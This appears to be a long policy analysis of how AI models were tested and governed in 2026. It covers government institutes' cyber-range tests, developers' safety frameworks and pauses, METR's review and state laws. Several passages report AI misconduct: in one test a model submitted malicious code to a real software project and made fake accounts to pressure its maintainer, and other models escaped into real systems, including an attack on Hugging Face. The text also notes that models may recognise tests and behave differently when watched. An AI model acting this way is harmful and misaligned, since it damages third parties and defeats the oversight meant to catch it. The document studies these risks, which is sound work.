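Voluntary access can still be extensive. In November 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, with the safeguards against hacking switched off. An outsider with a paid account could not have run this test, and would have measured the safeguards as much as the model.

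In return, developers learn about vulnerabilities in their models. Transformer reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several that AISI found. The most direct way for an institute to make a model safer is to find a vulnerability and tell the developer, which can then fix it. The institute doesn't need the power to forbid anything as long as the developer wants to know. The arrangement is much weaker when a developer already knows about a danger and prefers to go ahead.

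Testing is laborious. IFP, a Washington think tank that has estimated the cost of CAISI's work, points out that a model's performance depends on the software built around it, so testers have to experiment to find the set-up that brings out its full ability. They then have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning, in case it reached an answer by brute force or failed because the question was flawed. A success is stronger evidence than a failure, because a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, while one that doesn't may have been tested with the wrong set-up. Tests of every kind are also less informative when the model picks up signs that it is being tested, because it may behave differently elsewhere.

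An institute has an advantage over a licensing agency because it can report a worry early and say how unsure it is. The agency has to be able to defend a refusal in court, but an institute takes nothing away from anyone when it publishes a finding.

### Zero Energy

AISI measures models' hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated networks for them to attack. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The later version was also the first model to beat a simulated industrial control system.

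AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of British intelligence that advises organisations on computer security. The hardest, a network called Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The security firm SpecterOps worked on it with AISI, the NCSC reviewed the design, and the defences followed many practices that experts recommend.

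The main difference from earlier ranges is that the builders of Zero Energy did not plant a weakness for models to find. The technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the aim as learning whether models could discover and exploit an unintended route.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 11, and its twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

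The newer model was also faster and much cheaper. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI said the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before.

An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt, while its successors always succeeded. This difference probably reflects a real change in the models. If every model had been able to enter the network, the network might just have been badly built.

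Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that favoured the attacker: the safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. The missing safeguards weaken the finding least. Somebody may steal a model, or get around its safeguards as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, and a government needs to know what the model could do then. The lack of defenders matters more, because real companies have alarms and people who respond to them, and 15 hours is a fairly long time to go unnoticed. It is harder to judge how much the head start helped.

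AISI said the results supported OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI says a model meets this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy comes close to the second description, although a single simulated network is a small sample of hardened targets.

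OpenAI wrote this threshold and decided what should happen when a model reached it. AISI added outside evidence that the models were that capable. This was useful, since a developer's word about its own product is weak evidence, but OpenAI still defined what counted as dangerous.

### What the finding changed

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched the model a few days later, already rated "Critical", and AISI published its results about two weeks after the launch. Publication came too late to affect the release, which AISI had no power to delay.

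The immediate effect was new advice to possible victims. On the same day, the NCSC told organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier AI had changed their risks. It advised them to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' summary, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Zorz (2026) passed the warning on to security professionals in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

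The institute had expert authority here but no power to forbid. Its finding reached people who could protect themselves, and they took it seriously because a government security agency backed it. But it also shifted the work onto thousands of other companies, which now have to pay for faster repairs because one company released a model that many of them will never use. Some won't read the advice or can't afford to follow it. A licensing agency could at least have asked the developer to wait while the other companies caught up.

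The finding also means that AISI will have to build a harder test, because a test that a model passes every time can't show how much better the next model is, except perhaps by its speed and cost. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." In its budget for CAISI, IFP assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, which would let the centre move engineers to other work. But this range took five months to build and was beaten at the first attempt, which suggests that IFP's assumption is too optimistic, at least for hacking, and that a good institute would cost more than IFP thinks.

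The results also cannot be used to compare developers, because all three models came from OpenAI. AISI said only that it expected to test other companies' models on the range in future.

### When the danger comes from the test

Testers can cause the harm they are looking for. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), AISI's own account, describes a test in July of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access and no cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

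Other testers had similar trouble. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

A realistic test gives a model tools, a goal and something to attack, which are also what it needs to do damage. A sealed simulation such as Zero Energy is safer, but it takes months to build and still leaves out much of what a model would encounter outside it. There is no obvious reason to trust a government's containment more than a company's. The attack on Hugging Face gives countries some reason to license dangerous testing, and a country that did so would have to consider whether its own institute needed a licence.

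### Britain's institute and America's

Neither AISI nor CAISI is a regulator, and the two have agreed to share research and testing. They differ much more in resources and in standing with their own governments.

| | AISI (Britain) | CAISI (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, with no statute of its own by mid-2026 |
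| Funding in 2026 | Almost six times CAISI's according to Transformer, which implies a little under $90 million | About $15 million |
| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | Less than a third of AISI's |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary, by arrangement with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Publication | Publishes results and technical reports | Published reports until the administration stopped it in June 2026 |

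Congress appropriated up to $10 million of CAISI's $15 million budget for fiscal year 2026. The other $5 million is half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. IFP estimates the full cost of one technical specialist at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, CAISI's whole budget would pay for roughly 43 specialists and leave nothing for computing.

IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. A limited version that could run basic tests and set basic standards would cost $26 million. The White House requested $27 million for 2027, but it prepared the request before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed how good models had become at hacking. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million to match Britain's spending as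 a share of the government's total budget.

Congress has moved slowly towards a smaller figure. On 25 June 2026, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called this amount insufficient. He proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew the right number. The White House's science director, Michael Kratsios, also supports giving the centre more resources, FedScoop reports.

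Money is only part of the difference. Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, and the centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on alignment. But its leadership keeps changing. In April 2026 the White House removed the new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because it disliked his former employer, Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of the parent institute took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

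In Britain, AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works closely with the NCSC. These connections probably explain more of AISI's influence than its formal status does. When AISI has a finding about hacking, the NCSC, which must warn the country, has already reviewed the test. In the United States, by contrast, IFP found that the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

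The American government also restricted what CAISI could tell outsiders. In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The centre's earlier reports had covered models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and described serious security weaknesses that might affect American businesses using them.

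In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted that the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic espionage, had expertise the government needed. But he argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests and help companies avoid unsafe models. He did not mention another reason to publish, which is that an institute with no power to give orders has little besides publicity to put pressure on a developer that ignores it.

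Obernolte's bill would make the centre harder to abolish. The text from the House Science Committee (2026) would require the commerce secretary to establish the centre within 60 days of the bill becoming law. It also calls for a study of whether to move the centre and give it more authority, Transformer reports. A broader draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have the centre license the private auditors who check developers, although developers could still ignore the auditors' recommendations. Neither proposal would require the president's advisers to consult the centre before blocking a model, or to follow its findings.

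### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's main attempt to organise government testing was an executive order that bypassed CAISI. MoFo's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, another law firm's briefing, notes that he had withdrawn an earlier version over fears that it would make American AI less competitive. The third section of the version he signed, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a procedure for frontier models that covers only their ability to hack.

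The procedure begins with a classified benchmark. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop a way to measure models' advanced cyber abilities and to choose a threshold. The order directs them to consult the Commerce Department through CAISI's parent institute, but doesn't mention CAISI itself.

The director of the NSA then decides which models are over the threshold, after consulting other security officials and the president's science adviser. The order calls these "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.

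If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The order counts the 30 days back from that release, although people often describe the arrangement as a month's preview before public release. Customers could wait longer, because the partners would use the model first.

The partners are the most promising part of the scheme. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered models for defence where appropriate, and to set up a clearing house that finds software flaws and coordinates their repair. A dangerous test result would then give defenders a head start, which partly answers the objection that delaying a model achieves nothing unless somebody uses the time. Still, a few weeks is little time for a small hospital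 that struggles to install ordinary updates, and the developer can decline to take part.

The section ends by stating that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. Even if the government concludes that a model is exceptionally dangerous, the order gives it no power to delay the model's release.

In practice, developers may feel less free than the order's text suggests. Levi and colleagues find no penalty for staying out, but they think companies that do so may be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts, early access to federal security resources or a place among the trusted partners. They also report that some commentators fear the order is a step towards stricter regulation, while others consider a voluntary scheme too weak for the threat. A developer deciding whether to cooperate would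 also have to consider that, whatever the order said about licensing, officials might use other laws against it, as they did with Fable 5.

### A framework kept from the public

Officials met the 1 August deadline. Two days later, the White House said the voluntary framework was complete but would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is not, but the White House did not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* adds that the White House planned to discuss the framework with industry the next day.

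Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because published hacking tasks might help attackers, and developers could train their models on them until the scores meant little. But these reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework, which presumably includes how a developer submits a model and how the government protects its secrets. AISI managed to publish a technical report on Zero Energy along with its results.

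A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can do little to contest the designation. The order provides no appeal, and it lets officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so the company may not learn which tests put its model over the threshold. The order also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. Most executive orders include that sentence, but it matters more here because the evidence is secret. A judge might also find nothing to review, since a designation doesn't by itself forbid anything.

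The developer's real remedy is to stay out of the scheme, a choice others don't have. A smaller developer that wasn't shown the draft could not tell in August how the government would treat its next model, and a hospital that wanted early access had no published rules for applying.

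## The developers themselves: safety frameworks, pauses and withheld models

OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from its safety framework. In such a framework, a developer sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic introduced the first one in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, later compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and counted twelve developers that had one.

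A developer can carry out an authoritative strategy within its own company more easily than any government can. Its managers have expertise, information and rank, which are three of Roberts's four grounds for authority, and they can stop a training run the same day. But they also have a conflict of interest, because they want to sell the product they are judging.

### How Anthropic judges its own models

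Anthropic gives a detailed public account of who decides. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower of these two if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher if it could replace the rare specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. The third threshold covers models that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly commit sabotage, making a later catastrophe more likely. The fourth covers models that could automate research, beginning with AI research.

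Applying the research threshold requires a lot of judgement. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the change. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grew ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold instead. The company has to compare the current pace with an estimate of what the pace would be without much help from AI, which nobody can observe. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

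Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists write a Risk Report on the company's models. They describe the threats, the test results and the safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with training or release.

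The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who help choose the directors, usually learn of the decision afterwards. But both have to approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models would create much of the risk anyway.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. Employees can report breaches anonymously. An outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

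Reaching a threshold does not automatically stop anything. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, had concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the safety report assessed a single model, while the statement to investors was about where the company's research is heading.

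The difference matters because some of Anthropic's duties depend on a particular model crossing the threshold. When one does, the company must get an outside review if it has removed important information from the public Risk Report. It must also delay its work in two situations. If it is clearly ahead of every competitor, it has to wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it has to wait until it matches their precautions. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. With OpenAI and Google close behind, the first probably doesn't apply, and the second requires strong evidence about what rivals do in private.

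### Promises that moved

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Anthropic abandoned that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research.

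*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says it is better for a company to be honest about these constraints than to make promises it won't keep. It also warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The concern is reasonable because any developer can make the same argument, and if all of them do, no developer will have promised to stop.

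Anthropic had made a smaller change earlier, in May 2025, when it narrowed its security standard for models that might help make weapons, so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it applied the standard for the first time. Anthropic argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model hardly affected the weapons risk, which may be right. But a threshold is supposed to bind a company when compliance becomes difficult, and Anthropic relaxed the requirement just before it took effect.

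Other changes made the policy stricter. Version 3.0 introduced the Risk Reports and a published list of safety goals. In April 2026, the trust gained the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows how the company assesses its progress on its goals. Anthropic had promised that by January 2027 it would build an internal method for getting around its safeguards against weapons, and that the method would work at least as well as the efforts of all the outsiders it pays to try. In October it announced that it had met this goal early, after comparing the method with several months of outsiders' attempts. The goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have failed to meet it, but Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result.

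OpenAI calls its safety rules the Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, an internal safety group advises the company's leaders, who make the decisions, and a board committee oversees them. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, while one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable protections. In August 2026, it announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still hypothetical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

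Google DeepMind tightened some of its rules in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released on 17 April. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new capability levels and a higher standard of security against misuse, which covers insiders and well-funded criminal groups. It finds the new section on governance thin, and objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

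| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025; under revision in August 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by models; automated research | Chemical and biological weapons; hacking; AI that improves itself | Misuse; misalignment and automated AI research |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Google's own internal bodies |
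| Main loosening | Dropped the promise to stop whatever rivals do (2026) | May relax requirements if a rival takes fewer precautions (2025) | None as clear in version 3.1 |
| Main tightening | Regular Risk Reports; trust can demand outside review (2026) | Offline training and reviews before each wider use (2026) | Higher security standard (2026) |

### Models held back

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its skill at hacking, and gave it to selected organisations that could use it to find and repair software flaws. The thresholds in the company's safety framework did not require this, because none of them covers hacking. A developer can therefore be more careful than its framework requires, as well as less careful.

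The decision also made Anthropic responsible for choosing which defenders got a head start. A government might have given access first to its own agency for defending critical infrastructure, which still had none weeks later.

In August, OpenAI paused development for safety for the first time, halting some of its training for two weeks. Early that month, it said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for hacking, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. Its framework committed it to pausing development at that level while it worked out further safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, also cited the escape in which its models had attacked Hugging Face. It announced better security for research environments and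 closer monitoring of models' written reasoning. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September.

The threshold worked roughly as intended. OpenAI set it in advance, reached it and slowed down. But the pause was short, and OpenAI also decided when its new safeguards were good enough to continue.

Anthropic, with a similar kind of model, reached the opposite conclusion. It cited its 186-page Risk Report and argued that a pause was unnecessary while its safeguards held, as The Next Web recounts in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The two companies' models and safeguards differ, so both may have been right. Outsiders had no good way to tell, because the companies were not applying a shared standard.

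The August repairs did not prevent another failure in September, when an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers be required to document their safety measures before continuing training that rewards a model for success. Ideally this documentation would amount to a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those used for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI called a full safety case an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

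OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out what had changed and describes rules for research, use by staff, and release. OpenAI now trains frontier models without a live internet connection. Its strongest models continually test the barriers for weaknesses, and a central system can cut off a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Reviewers must approve a model before staff can use it and again before release.

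These are sensible repairs to a fault that OpenAI found in its own systems, and it introduced them within two months. They work best against dangers similar to the last accident. They are less suited to a model that does harm through the work its developer asked it to do, because such a model would not need an internet connection during training.

### Six weeks, or perhaps three days

By September, Amodei had changed his mind about pace, and Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the improvement of AI so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller research projects would continue.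 Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects the delay to do little to postpone dangerous abilities. Its model's median estimate is two to three days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company will have better methods when the large training run starts and will recover most of the lost time.

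As an experiment, Amodei also committed Anthropic to waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Lifland expects this to matter more if the company keeps it up, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The agreement between the two estimates is therefore not independent evidence.

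Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, several times what his company has adopted. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The comparison assumes that disaster is close and that slowing down has no benefit beyond the delay itself. Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve its safeguards, and six weeks of security work could be valuable even if it hardly changes the date of the next breakthrough. Nobody has published an estimate of that benefit to compare with the two or three days.

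Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement (Parekh 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). The rise fits Lifland's estimate that the company was giving up little. It may also mean that some investors valued the caution, in which case some kinds of restraint do not put a company at a competitive disadvantage.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

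Outsiders can rarely check a developer's judgement about its own models, but METR had a chance to in the autumn of 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August.

Anthropic argues in the report that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. It claims that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that the bad behaviour it knows about would do little damage, and that a severe flaw affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It admits that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken much of the evidence. Claude, the model family whose trustworthiness is in question, also reviewed the risk assessment, and the report includes that review.

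METR published its review of this argument on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

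This endorsement is much weaker than it first appears. If the models are safe because they can't yet do enough harm, that reason will stop applying as they improve, and METR doubted that the company would notice when that happened.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested. METR could report this conclusion but not the examples.

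A second assessment followed on 5 November, covering how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to help from AI, and found that the August report had understated the acceleration.

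Five days later, Anthropic declared the research threshold met. Its explanation relied on what it expected from future models, while METR had measured an acceleration that had already happened. The two findings are compatible, because METR's estimate covers tasks with clear instructions and the threshold concerns AI progress as a whole. Still, METR, an outside group with access to the data, had found the company's account too reassuring.

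Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, since speeding up other developers could undermine safety. But everyone else has to decide whether to trust METR without seeing most of that evidence. Anthropic also controlled what METR could see.

### How well developers keep their word

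*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The scores depend on what the companies disclosed, so a company that kept its excellent security secret would get no credit for it. The zeros are better evidence that outsiders couldn't check the promise than that the companies had broken it. But for anyone deciding whether to rely on a voluntary commitment, being unable to check it is nearly as bad as knowing it was broken.

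The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asked a panel of experts to grade developers more broadly in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no developer got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The panel applied its own standards, which were stricter than what the developers had promised. Both studies predate the Risk Reports and the pauses of 2026.

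Developers' own admissions can be more revealing because they concern specific rules. In the public log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that in the first year it completed one round of tests three days late and ran some tests without basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. The longer interval may well have produced better tests, but the change shows that a developer can relax a rule it has broken, which someone who breaks a law normally can't do.

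Some employees left over these arrangements. In its September 2026 newsletter, the Center for AI Safety reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

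On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told safety-minded staff to do the same in an essay entitled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. There is some evidence that departures have an effect. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman discussed a joint pause with rival developers after public warnings and resignations.

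Following Bengio's advice would also weaken a safeguard at Anthropic. The company shares the full version of each Risk Report with at least 200 employees, partly so that they can object if the public version hides too much. This only works if the company has employees who are willing to object. Those who stay aren't necessarily complacent. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent, while judging current models to be low-risk.

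### Why let them decide at all?

Developers know things that nobody else does. OpenAI had early evidence of Astra's hacking ability while the model was still unreleased, and it learned of September's breach from its own systems. An agency would have had to learn of both from the company. Developers also control the computers, so they can stop a dangerous experiment without proving their case to a judge. And they can act on a suspicion, as Anthropic did with a kind of danger its policy didn't list.

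Amodei also believes that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top", in which others copy its precautions. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they rejected. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. Precautions that are easy to adopt could plausibly spread this way, and Amodei is well placed to see it happen, though he also has an obvious interest in believing it. The approach is less likely to work for a precaution that would make a company lose its lead. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for a leading company, and that such a company also speeds up the whole field.

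Many of the developers' employees doubt that restraint will spread without help. In July 2026, 1,386 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to create ways to control the pace of AI development.

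Developers' leaders increasingly agree that someone else should have the final say. In its policy, Anthropic favours having third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. Amodei wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal training. Lifland expects such decisions to be contentious because the science of measuring risk is immature, but still prefers them to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. Developers' knowledge is a strong reason to require them to act when they see danger, but a weaker reason to let them decide that there is none.

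### The accord and the state laws

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as a two-page document with four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses it, and an independent committee of the board makes sure the company fixes any problems.

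The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. It had no deadlines at first, but on 3 December the signatories agreed to some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards in place, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet.

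The auditors have no deadline. The companies also set the standards they will be audited against, and they choose and pay the auditors, who may be reluctant to upset a client. Microsoft and Amazon, which train large models of their own, did not sign.

Three states have gone further by passing laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which makes a previously voluntary promise enforceable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May in response, applies parts of the company's existing approach to the requirements of California and the European Union. OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework contains other internal practices that go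 beyond the law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers, and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois will require published frameworks from the same date. Its law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

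The fines are small for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single training run. They may matter mainly because a public finding that a developer broke its own rules could alarm customers, employees and investors. The reporting deadlines should also give officials information that companies now share only by choice.

All three laws leave the developer to write most of its own framework, so a company that promises less has less to comply with. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, and its statement on AI policy supports two California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for auditors. The Illinois audits begin in 2028. Anthropic changed its framework five times in the first seven months of 2026, so the auditors may be checking rules that are only a few weeks old.

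## Speed and coherence: what is gained when few decide

Anthropic and OpenAI released 14 flagship models in the 265 days to 22 September 2026, or one every 19 days, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (*平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了*, 2026). At that pace, they would release about 27 between the signing of the Illinois law in July 2026 and its first audits in 2028. Anthropic sped up during the year, from one model every 46 days in the first half to one every 26 days in the second. Customers switch models almost as fast. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models have a half-life of six weeks in use, based on data from Vercel, a company that hosts software.

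An authoritative strategy might help in two ways. A few people can usually decide sooner than many. They can also decide once for everybody, so the most optimistic developer doesn't settle the matter for the others.

### How long it takes to decide

Part of the gain in speed comes from sharing information among fewer people. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) points out that the cost of sharing information rises with the size of a committee. Suppose each member needs an hour to explain what they know. Six members need six hours if each addresses the whole room, but 30 if they have to talk in pairs, because each must explain everything to five others. Three members would need three hours in the first case and six in the second.

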